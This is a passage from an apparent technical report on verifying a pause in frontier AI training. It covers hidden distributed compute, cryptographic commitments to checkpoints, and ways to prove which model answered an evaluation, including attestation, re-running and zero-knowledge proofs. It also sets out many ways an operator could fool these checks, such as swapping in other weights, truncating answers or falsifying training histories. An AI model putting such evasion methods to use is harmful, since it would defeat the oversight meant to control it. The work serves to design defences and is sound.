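| $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
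| $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

The last column is lower because each site has too little memory for a large model, so the operator has to train a small one for longer than is efficient. Rahman recommends that registration rules limit memory as well as computing speed, which would raise the cost of the $10^{25}$ run by about half. The results depend heavily on extrapolation. The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies, and the largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used less than a hundredth of $10^{26}$ operations.

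Rahman concludes that small sites can defeat every existing or proposed compute threshold, and that technical countermeasures alone are not enough. Rahman expects that combining chip registries with rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work would make hidden runs detectable again. A distributed run needs staff to buy, install and repair equipment in hundreds of places, and any of those staff might report it. Its large purchases also leave records. But Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective only against private operators, and gives them a low rating against states.

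Others are less confident that monitoring can keep up. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes an operator who splits a run among several cloud companies so that no single provider sees anything unusual. Detecting this would require the providers to share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a broader objection by Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. The paper calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and says frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling.

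For a hold, though, whether other machines could keep pace with a frontier run matters more than whether they could cross a fixed threshold. Rahman's 34-site network has 544 chips and an efficiency of 0.37. If it could run the paused model at that efficiency, it would take 60 days to make the progress a 100,000-chip run makes in about three hours.

A network of small sites probably couldn't continue the paused run nearly as well as it could train a new model, because a new model can be sized to fit each site. A trillion-parameter model with 14 TB of training state needs the memory of at least 175 H100s, or eleven 16-chip sites working together over the internet. Rahman's $10^{26}$-operation case splits the model only between pairs of sites, and its 75,000 chips still achieve less than 3% of what they could do in one building. Most of that loss seems to be time spent waiting for the network.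 These estimates are very sensitive to the assumptions. Parshall uses a modified version of the same simulator, assumes links ten times faster, and estimates that only 298 small sites would be needed for $10^{26}$ operations.

A dozen islands of about 2,000 chips look like a bigger threat to a pause than thousands of tiny ones. Each could hold the entire model, and Parshall's figures suggest that distributing the run across them would reduce output by less than a fifth. At 3.3 MW each, the islands would also be below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

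### How far could a hidden run get?

The advance of a hidden run, in days of progress at the original pace, is

$$A = \frac{u}{r}\,\eta\,(T - d),$$

where $u$ is the hidden share of the world's compute, $r$ is the share that the paused run used, $\eta$ is the efficiency of the hidden chips compared with the original cluster, $T$ is the length of the hold in days, and $d$ is the number of days before the hidden run gets going.

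In its supporting analysis for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) if it began a year before an agreement and the US enforced the plan's policies competently. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of *Plan A*, say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% or so would have to be found by other means, and it is about ten times the optimistic estimate of 0.1%.

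A tenth of a percent sounds negligible, but a single training run is also a small part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. On that basis, 0.1% is 22,000 chips, while a run on 100,000 H100s uses about 0.45%. The optimistic figure is therefore more than a fifth of the run. With an efficiency of 0.8 and no delay, the formula gives:

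| Hidden share of world compute | H100-equivalents | 14-day hold | 60-day hold | 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2,200 | 0.2 days | 1.1 days | 1.6 days |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 2.5 days | 11 days | 16 days |
| 1.4% | 308,000 | 34 days | 148 days | 222 days |

If 1.4% of the world's compute were unmonitored, the hidden run would move faster than the original did. Even at 0.1%, the AI Futures Project's optimistic figure, the hidden chips could do about $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 60 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5's training. To limit the hidden run to about a day of progress, the reviewer would need to leave only 0.01% unmonitored.

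The world total has grown since 2025, but how far a hidden run could advance depends on the ratio of hidden chips to chips used by the paused run. *Plan A* describes a scenario with 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029 and a covert project with about 500,000, or 0.25%. If the paused run used a million H100-equivalents, the hidden run would advance 24 days in a 60-day hold.

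These figures may be too high, because they assume that one operator controls all the hidden chips and can connect them efficiently. They may be too low for reinforcement learning if the declared machines do most of the computation, as in Clymer's scenario. An operator that secretly continued the run could use the more advanced model in secret whether or not the approved run resumed, or try to insert its weights into the approved run when training resumed.

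## How does a cryptographic commitment fix the approved checkpoint?

The reviewer needs a record of exactly where the approved run stopped, to prevent the operator from resuming it with weights from a hidden run. A full copy of the checkpoint would work, but few operators would give a foreign organization 15 TB of their most valuable files. They can instead provide a cryptographic commitment, a short value that ties the operator to those files without revealing them.

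### From a hash to a commitment

A hash function turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. There are far more possible files than 32-byte values, so some files must share a hash, but nobody knows how to find two that do.

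Because the operator prepares the checkpoint itself, it could search for any two files with the same hash, then show one to the reviewer and train from the other. With SHA-256, finding such a pair by brute force would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, compared with $2^{256}$ to match a file that someone else has chosen. Neither is feasible, but an agreement should exclude older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, because researchers have already produced pairs of files that share a hash under each.

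A commitment must be binding, so that the operator cannot later present different data, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the data from the published value. A plain hash is binding but may not hide much, since anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers briefed on an unpublished Anthropic result, posted a hash of the paper's title to prove later that he knew it. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones.

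Nobody could guess a trillion weights, but a learning rate or a step number is easy to guess. The operator therefore puts a secret random value $r$, of perhaps 32 bytes, in front of the data $x$ before hashing:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, x)$$

The operator publishes $c$. To open the commitment later, it reveals $r$ and $x$, and the reviewer recalculates the hash. Until then, nobody can confirm a guess at $x$ without $r$. The random value $r$ needs a fixed length, because otherwise the operator could move the boundary between $r$ and $x$ and claim to have committed to slightly different data.

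### Signing and timing

A hash does not show who made it, so the operator signs the commitment with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The operator then cannot easily disown the commitment unless it can plausibly claim that someone stole the key.

The reviewer also needs proof of when the operator signed. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, issues certificates that last about ten minutes and uses a timestamp or log entry to show that a signature was made in that period. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that let anyone with one stolen login token keep making valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed it on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it. During a hold, a similar flaw could let an operator backdate a commitment. The reviewer can avoid this by recording when it received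 the commitment and publishing the value immediately.

Publishing the commitment also prevents the operator from giving different ones to different parties. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a public log of model signatures, which helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. In a hold, a similar log would expose an operator that signed two checkpoints for the same stop.

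The operator must make the commitment before the evaluation begins. Suppose again that the operator stops a run at step 400,000 and has a side branch in storage. If it committed only after thirty days of tests, it could let the reviewer test the main run and then commit to the branch. The reviewer should also keep its test questions secret until it receives the commitment. Otherwise, the operator could prepare a checkpoint that does badly on the dangerous tasks being tested.

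The delay between stopping the run and committing to the checkpoint should also be short. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a model as early as possible because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. For a paused run, a deadline of several hours seems reasonable.

Recent discoveries complicate the choice of signature method. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Aaronson reports a separate AI discovery, a quantum algorithm that attacks the structured lattices some post-quantum methods rely on. The algorithm is impractical even on a large quantum computer.

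The cautious choice is a signature scheme built only from hash functions, a type that NIST has also standardised. The commitment already depends on a hash function, so such a scheme adds no new mathematical assumption. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argued in July that language models do not threaten symmetric ciphers, which are closely related to hash functions. At that time, the best attack that Anthropic's model had found on AES, the standard cipher, covered seven of its ten rounds. AI has advanced considerably since July, so an operator might commit with two unrelated hash functions. To cheat, the operator would then need two different files that had matching hashes under both functions.

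### What the commitment has to cover

If the operator commits only to the weights, it can still change what happens next. A model with a single weight is enough to show this. Its optimiser keeps one running average, $m$, and each step calculates

$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,m_t + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.1\,m_{t+1},$$

where $w$ is the weight and $g$ the gradient. Batch A pulls the weight towards 0, so $g = w$, and batch B pulls it towards 2, so $g = w - 2$. All three runs in the table start from the same weight, 1.000.

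| Starting average | Order of batches | Weight after one step | Weight after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B | 0.855 | 0.839 |
| −0.5 | A, B | 0.945 | 1.001 |
| 0.5 | B, A | 1.055 | 0.999 |

The second run differs from the first only in its optimiser value, and the third only in its data order.

An operator could exploit this deliberately, and a reviewer who had hashed only the weights would still find a perfect match at the restart. Ignoring the gradients, a starting average of $m$ in the example eventually moves the weight by about $-0.9m$. To get the weight from 1 to roughly 3, the operator can leave the weight unchanged and set the average to −2.2. Doing the same for every weight in a large model might move the approved checkpoint most of the way to a side branch within a few dozen steps. The gradients would partly counteract this, and real optimisers usually keep a second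 average that complicates the arithmetic.

The commitment therefore has to include the whole training state, together with the code, settings and data that determine the next steps:

| Item | Approximate size for a trillion weights | What the operator could change if it were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, at both stored precisions | 6 TB | The model itself |
| Optimiser values | 8 TB | The direction and size of the next updates |
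| State of the random number generators | Small | Any random choices made during training |
| Position in the data and order of what remains | Small, plus a hash for each piece of data | What the model learns next |
| Code and settings | Small | How the model learns, including the learning rate |

A run paused during reinforcement learning has no fixed list of remaining data, so the operator would instead commit to the tasks, the program that scores the attempts, and any finished attempts not yet used for training.

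The operator may have good reasons to change the code during a hold, such as fixing a bug. It could declare the change and commit to the new version, which would let the reviewer compare it with the old one. This also gives the reviewer some control over better training recipes the operator might develop during the pause.

Before the current interest in pauses, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed hashing successive checkpoints along with the settings, seeds, data order and optimiser values, so that another party could check that the developer had trained on the data it declared. The method cannot show that those data are free of manipulation. Berghoff assumed that large models had up to about 134 million weights, and a trillion-weight model is roughly 7,500 times larger.

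### A hash tree for 15 TB

A single hash of the whole checkpoint would be binding, but the reviewer would need all 15 TB to check any part of it. A hash tree lets the operator prove one piece at a time. The operator first cuts the checkpoint into pieces of 64 MB, which gives

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 234{,}000$$

pieces. It hashes each piece $x_i$ with its position $i$ and its own random value $r_i$ to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, the results in pairs, and so on:

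$$\text{leaf}_i = H(0 \,\|\, i \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, x_i), \qquad \text{parent} = H(1 \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The 0 and the 1 prevent the operator from passing off a parent as a leaf. Each round halves the number of hashes, from about 234,000 to 117,000 and eventually to one. This takes 18 rounds, because 234,000 is between $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) and $2^{18}$ (about 262,000). The operator signs and publishes the final hash, called the root.

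To prove that a piece belongs to the checkpoint, the operator reveals the piece, its random value and the hash that was paired with it in each of the 18 rounds. The reviewer repeats the 18 calculations and compares the result with the published root. The hashes add only 18 × 32 = 576 bytes to the 64 MB piece. Each piece needs its own random value because one of the 18 hashes might belong to a neighbouring piece that holds easily guessed settings, which the reviewer could otherwise confirm by hashing guesses.

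Spot checks can find widespread changes. If 1% of the pieces in a file differ from the committed ones, 300 random checks, covering only 19 GB, have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a single 64 MB piece can hold 32 million weights at two bytes each, which might be enough for a harmful change, and 300 checks would almost certainly miss a change confined to one piece. The reviewer should therefore have the whole tree recalculated at the restart.

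Hashing all the files is quick enough. In Amodo's experiments with memory wipes, a processor computed about 41 million hashes a second. If each hash took in 64 bytes, the block size of SHA-256, it processed about 2.6 GB a second. At that speed, hashing 15 TB would take about 95 minutes, or eight hours at a fifth of the speed. The pieces can also be split among machines, and 100 processors running at the full speed would finish in about a minute. Reading the files from storage might well take longer than hashing them.

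### When an honest checkpoint fails to match

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, byte for byte. Two files can hold the same model and still differ in their bytes, so an honest operator could set off a false alarm in several ways.

The most likely cause of a hash mismatch is a change in the number of chips. When a model is split across chips, training software often saves one file for each part. If the run stopped on 4,096 chips and restarts on 8,192, the same numbers may be saved in twice as many files, each half the size, and none of the old file hashes will match. An extra file in a folder can also cause a failure. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to confirm that nobody has added, removed or modified any files before checking the signature.

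Converting a checkpoint to a smaller number format causes a different problem because rounding discards information. The number 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. About 65,000 different 32-bit numbers round to each 16-bit one, so the reviewer cannot recover the original file from the rounded one.

Companies also compress models before serving them, often to eight or four bits per weight. This process, called quantisation, typically divides a group of weights by a shared scale factor and rounds the results to whole numbers. With a scale factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 is stored as 12 and read back as 0.12. Quantisation changes the file's bytes, although the model behaves much as before. CoSAI treats a quantised model as a new product that needs its own signature.

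A canonical layout solves the problem of files split in different ways. It is a set of rules that produces the same bytes for the same training state. The rules would put the weights in a fixed order by name, set the number format and byte order, leave out timestamps, and cut the result into 64 MB pieces however many chips the run used. The operator would rearrange its files into this layout each time before hashing them. Everyone would have to agree on the layout before the run began, since an operator that could choose it later might leave something out.

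For rounding and quantisation, the operator instead commits to the original weights, the conversion program and the converted file. The reviewer can then have the program rerun on the original weights, perhaps in a sealed auditing room like the one Cankaya proposes, and check that it produces exactly the same file. This works only if the program rounds the same way every time. If the quantisation method chooses its scale factors by running the model on sample text, the operator has to commit to that text too. Conversion takes a single pass through a few terabytes, so the reviewer can have all of it repeated rather than just a sample.

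### Model signing today

Software for signing model files already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program lists every file in the model with its hash, signs the list and stores the signature separately, so the model files stay unchanged. The signer can use a company certificate, a plain key pair or Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

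CoSAI recommends this format and explains how it can handle large models. The program can hash files in parallel and could hash very large ones in portions. It then puts the list of hashes into a canonical form and can calculate one root hash for the whole model from it, which is close to what a hold would need.

Model signing has been adopted, but only to a limited extent. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, an online library, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can check the signatures themselves. IBM uses the same software but calls model signing experimental and warns of changes that could break compatibility. OpenSSF describes an experiment with Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, to make signing easier for publishers.

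NVIDIA and IBM sign finished models for customers who trust the publisher but worry about tampering during delivery, whereas a reviewer distrusts the publisher. The signing format could also list optimiser files and training settings, but it uses ordinary file hashes, so an operator would need to add random values to hide the contents of small, guessable files. The larger task is to agree on what the list must contain, because a signature can be valid even if the list is incomplete.

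### The chips, the copies and the history

A file on a drive can match the commitment while the chips run something else, so the reviewer needs further checks to tie the tests to the committed file. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a chip's built-in software hash the weights in its memory at random moments, so that the operator cannot swap in the right ones just before a scheduled check. The software would have to locate the weights in memory. Each chip also holds only a slice of the model, so the slices would have to correspond to pieces of the hash tree. A newer format is meant to lock weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

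Copying a checkpoint does not change its hash, so a matching hash does not rule out a second copy being trained abroad. Random values do not help, because they protect the published commitment and do not affect the files.

The operator can also commit to a checkpoint with a false history. It might train to step 410,000, label the result step 400,000 and sign it on time. The commitment would hold the operator to that label but would not show that the label was true. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, similarly notes that a software package's hash shows that the bytes have not changed, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes". Nesbitt proposes adding signed records of who built the package and how, which help when the attacker is someone other than the signer. In a hold, the operator would sign those records too, so the reviewer would have to test them by repeating some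 of the training steps.

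## How can a reviewer know that the model tested is the committed checkpoint?

A reviewer who tests a model remotely sends questions to a server and gets text back. The text could come from an older, weaker checkpoint than the committed one, or from a copy that the operator has trained to refuse dangerous requests. The operator could also run the committed checkpoint but distort the result by adding hidden instructions to each question, cutting the model's reasoning short, or sending only the most alarming questions to another model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) describes similar tricks by companies that want to save money, and says customers cannot detect rare uses of these tricks from the text alone.

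The reviewer therefore needs evidence that ties each answer to the committed weights. The operator should also commit to the inference code, any hidden prompt and the other settings before the tests begin. There are four main ways to get this evidence:

| Remedy | What it establishes | What the reviewer must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the committed file on a machine the reviewer controls | Every answer came from the committed file | The reviewer's own machine | A secure site that the operator also accepts |
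| Hardware attestation | A protected processor loaded particular code and weights | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering | Suitable chips, but little extra computing |
| Re-run a sample of answers | The sampled answers match the committed weights | The machine that does the re-running | Computing for the sample, and reproducible arithmetic |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give the stated output in a whole-number version of the model | The mathematics and the checking program | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary serving |

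### A trusted machine or a trusted chip

The most direct remedy is to load the file on the reviewer's own machine, which hashes each piece, checks the pieces against the published root, and runs the model. Testing needs only the weights, and the hash tree lets the operator hand over those pieces without the optimiser values. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 TB, which one processor could hash in about 13 minutes at the speed Amodo measured. Four servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run a model of that size.

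Confirming that the tested model is the committed checkpoint is difficult because the operator has to bring its weights to a machine it does not control. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where neither can see the other's material. The reviewer needs this secrecy too, since a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that small clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built. The reviewer's experts would also have to read the operator's inference code, since it could contain a filter.

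With hardware attestation, the model stays on the operator's machines and the reviewer relies on a chip with a protected area. The chip's maker puts a secret key inside the chip. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it loads, and that software hashes the weights. The reviewer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, so the operator cannot reuse an old signature. If the signature is valid under the maker's certificate and the hashes match the commitment, the reviewer knows which software and weights the chip loaded, as long as nobody has tampered with the chip.

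Companies already use this technology, often under the name confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a version in which only servers shown to be trustworthy can read users' data. Harack says Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. He also describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on one another's private data.

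Attestation is less suitable for a hold between rival states. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the method requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It also says current versions typically do not suit models with several terabytes of weights. The operator would have the chips in its own building throughout the hold, and a Chinese reviewer checking an American company would probably rely on another American company's keys. Harack writes that "it might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break today's confidential computing.

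### Re-running answers and the rounding problem

The reviewer can instead run the evaluation on the operator's servers, then rerun a random sample of the questions on the committed weights in a sealed room like the one in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. A 1% sample needs 1% of the evaluation's computing, so the trusted machine can be small. The paper's design keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature.

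The operator must not know in advance which answers the reviewer will check. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the reviewer should also choose the random seeds. Otherwise, the operator could try many seeds until the real model gave a harmless answer, and that answer would pass the re-run.

Answers that did come from the committed checkpoint may also fail the re-run, because rounding depends on the order of the additions. If a chip kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add up a great many products, so the order can still change the result.

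These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token.

The reviewer can feed the recorded answer into the committed model and check at each position whether the model would have picked the recorded token. Each check uses the recorded text up to that point, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. If rounding changed 1% of choices and a substitute model changed 10%, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 10 mismatches in the first case and 100 in the second, which the reviewer could easily tell apart. However, an operator who altered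 only a few words, such as the quantities in a recipe, might stay within the number of mismatches the reviewer allows for rounding.

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) propose comparing compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, which gives the reviewer more to compare than the text alone. The comparison still needs a tolerance because rounding affects the internal values too.

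Deterministic software removes the need for a tolerance by fixing the order of the additions. Shen and colleagues measured a slowdown of 8.7%. At that rate, 30 days of testing would take less than three days longer. The operator may be able to avoid the slowdown, because *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that software simulating a GPU can predict and reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly. The reviewer's work would then probably be slower instead, since simulating a chip normally takes longer than using one.

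### What FlashProve proves

Re-running requires a trusted machine that holds the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator does the heavy computation on its own chips, and the reviewer checks the result on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November, and Song knows of no more efficient system for proving a complete inference. It works roughly as follows:

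1. **Conversion and commitment.** The operator converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, which leaves no doubt about rounding. It then publishes a fingerprint that fixes the converted weights without revealing them.
2. **Recording.** After the model has replied, the operator's prover program repeats the computation and records the intermediate numbers.
3. **Encoding.** The prover adds redundancy to the record with a Reed–Solomon code, so that changing one number changes a large share of the encoded values. It puts the encoded values into a hash tree.
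4. **Challenge.** A hash of the commitments determines which random positions the prover must open, so the operator cannot choose convenient ones. Random masking keeps the opened values from revealing anything about the weights.
5. **Checking.** The reviewer's program confirms that the opened values fit the hash tree and the model's equations. An operator who faked part of the computation would have only a negligible chance of passing.

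The FlashProve team tested the prototype on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, of which roughly 17 billion are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. It also reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, and that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

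Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving across runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Song describes the baseline as prefill, in which the model only reads text. Generating text takes longer per token, so the overhead is probably lower for long answers. Either way, this is a large advance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the one previous system to prove Maverick's output needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens.

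*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, says that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. One matching token is weak evidence that the model tested is the committed one, because different models often choose the same next token. If a substitute agreed with the committed model four times in five, the reviewer would need 14 independent checks for a 95% chance of catching it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice.

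FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the operator cuts short still passes the check. The operator could therefore end an answer in an evaluation just before the dangerous part.

The whole-number version differs slightly from the 16-bit model. Solberg reports that their top choices differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the reviewer tested the 16-bit model, an honest operator couldn't prove some of the model's answers. Testing the whole-number version avoids this, but the run will resume from the original weights. The loss of ability may be small. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

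The running code may also differ from the protocol that was proved secure. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the code all match.

Verifying a hold would also require linking FlashProve's fingerprint to the hash-tree root that the operator published at the stop. Unless a further proof showed that the converted weights came from the committed file, someone the reviewer trusts would have to load that file in a sealed room and check. But a reviewer with a sealed room could run the tests there, so the proofs help most when the room is too small for the evaluation or available only briefly.

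Two newer systems address some of these gaps but have others. Sable proves whole replies, including the sampling, for contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve-Next checks random parts of the ordinary floating-point computation, so it needs no whole-number version. Its default settings, though, allow just under half of an answer's tokens to violate the sampling rule. This limit may catch a company that uses a cheaper model, but it could miss an operator who makes a dangerous answer harmless by changing a few words.

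### Proving every answer or only some

Proving everything a large company serves would take far too much computing time, but an evaluation can be much smaller. Suppose a reviewer collects 10,000 answers, each filling a 1,024-token window. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 proves a batch of 24 requests in 221–226 seconds, which gives the times in the table. The last two columns show the chance that a random sample includes at least one substituted answer if the operator substituted 100 or 20 of the 10,000.

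| Answers proved | Time on one H100 | Size of the proofs | Chance if 100 are substitutes | Chance if 20 are substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48 minutes | 5.6 GB | 95% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 hours | 19 GB | Over 99.9% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 26 hours | 188 GB | 100% | 100% |

These chances of detection hold only if the proof fails for every substituted answer, which the default one-token check does not ensure. But a single chip could prove every answer in an evaluation of this size in about a day, so there would be little reason to prove only a sample.

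A much larger evaluation might use 1,000 chips for ten days, or 10,000 chip-days. At 70 to 95 times the compute, proving all of it would take 700,000 to 950,000 chip-days, which is seven to ten days on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Proving a random 1% of the answers would take 7,000 to 9,500 chip-days, less than the evaluation itself. If the operator had substituted 300 answers, that sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

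The reviewer should therefore prove every answer to the most important questions and sample the rest, because a few answers can decide an evaluation. Choosing the whole sample at once also saves time, because the answers can then be proved in batches. According to Razzaq, one H100 proves 17.41 tokens a second when it handles requests one at a time and 111.23 in batches of 24.

FlashProve cannot yet cover the long tasks on which evaluators test AI agents, because those tasks run far beyond 1,024 tokens. Re-running can cover them, along with random sampling and the original number format, and takes about as much compute as the inference itself. If the two sides can agree on a sealed room, re-running is the better choice for now.

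### Fine-tuning a test copy during the hold

Proving that the reviewer tested the right model does not show that the tests were good. The questions may have missed the dangerous ability, or the model may have the ability but not show it when asked directly. Even when a score is measured well, confirming that it is below an agreed limit does not show that the limit addresses the risk, as Baker and colleagues point out.

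Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the model does not show when asked, so an agreement would exempt fine-tuning from the ban on weight updates. A few thousand worked examples may be enough to stop the model from refusing or to teach it the format of a task.

The exception can require very little compute. Suppose the paused run has used 100,000 chips for 100 days to train on 20 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning a copy on 100 million tokens would take about 50 chip-days at the same efficiency, or 43 seconds on the full cluster. Reinforcement learning could take much more. The greater danger is that the operator might keep the fine-tuned copy, which could be better at dangerous tasks than the checkpoint under review.

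A workable exception could use tools that the hold needs anyway:

1. **Separation.** The reviewer makes the copy from the committed file in the sealed room, on machines with their own power supply and no connection to the cluster. The committed file itself stays read-only.
2. **Limits.** The agreement caps the number of copies, the amount of training data and the chip-hours.
3. **Logging.** For each job, the reviewer records hashes of the starting weights, data, code, settings and finished weights. Repeating a 50-chip-day job in full is affordable and would confirm that the tested copy came from the committed checkpoint.
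4. **Testing.** Only agreed results leave the room.
5. **Destruction.** The reviewer wipes the memory, using a proof of secure erasure, and physically destroys any drives that held the copy.

Low-rank adaptation would make the copy easier to control, because all the changes are in the small add-on. A reviewer looking for the most dangerous abilities may still need to fine-tune some copies in full, because a model can learn more that way. If the operator had to prove a fine-tuned model's answers with FlashProve, each fully fine-tuned copy would need its own conversion and commitment.

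The log needs almost as much protection as the fine-tuned weights. The operator still has the original checkpoint, and could use the logged training data, code, settings and random seeds to recreate the fine-tuned copy after the reviewer destroys it. These records should therefore stay in the sealed room. The operator should receive only their hashes, made with secret random values so that it cannot guess the settings.

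Fine-tuning on the main cluster would be harder to contain. It would set off sensors that look for training, and the operator could use the permitted job as cover for a forbidden one. If it must run there, the reviewer should schedule the job on separately metered racks and wipe them before they return to ordinary work.

Even the test results can help the operator improve the model. If a detailed report showed that one type of example had greatly increased the model's skill, the operator could add similar examples to the run's remaining data. The reviewer could report only whether the model passed each test, and keep the detailed results confidential until the operator had committed to the data and settings for the resumed run.

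## How can a reviewer check that training resumed from that checkpoint?

When the run is released, the reviewer can hash the files the operator says it will load and compare the result with the published root. But the chips may load different files, and the operator could replace the weights an hour later. The reviewer therefore needs evidence about the training that follows. The most direct way to get it is to repeat some of that training and check whether the results match.

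### Repeating part of the run

The operator keeps a training transcript, which records the code, the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. The steps between one checkpoint and the next form a segment. To check a segment, the reviewer does three things:

1. It loads the training state from the start of the segment onto a machine it trusts, and confirms that the hash matches the committed one.
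2. It runs the recorded code on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps.
3. It compares the result with the committed checkpoint at the end of the segment.

The first segment after the hold must start from the approved root, and every later segment must start from the exact state where the previous one ended. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that without this rule a trainer could submit valid segments from one run and the final model from another. A reviewer can enforce the rule just by comparing hashes. If every segment is genuine and all the hashes match, the current weights descend from the approved checkpoint.

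Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Suppose the operator trains for 100 days after the hold on 100,000 chips, at ten seconds a step, and saves 1,000 checkpoints. Each segment between checkpoints then covers 864 steps and takes the cluster 2.4 hours. A trusted machine with 1,000 chips would need ten days to repeat one segment. The reviewer therefore has to choose a few segments, or parts of segments, to repeat, and the operator will try to cheat in the others.

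### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Researchers first developed this kind of check for other purposes. Berghoff's 2020 proposal for hashing checkpoints already let the checker choose which transitions to repeat. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to help a company prove it had trained a model that someone later stole, or check work it had outsourced to strangers. The trainer logs the model's weights at intervals, along with the examples used in each step. To save effort, the checker repeats only the segments where the weights changed most, because a forged log is likely to contain large jumps.

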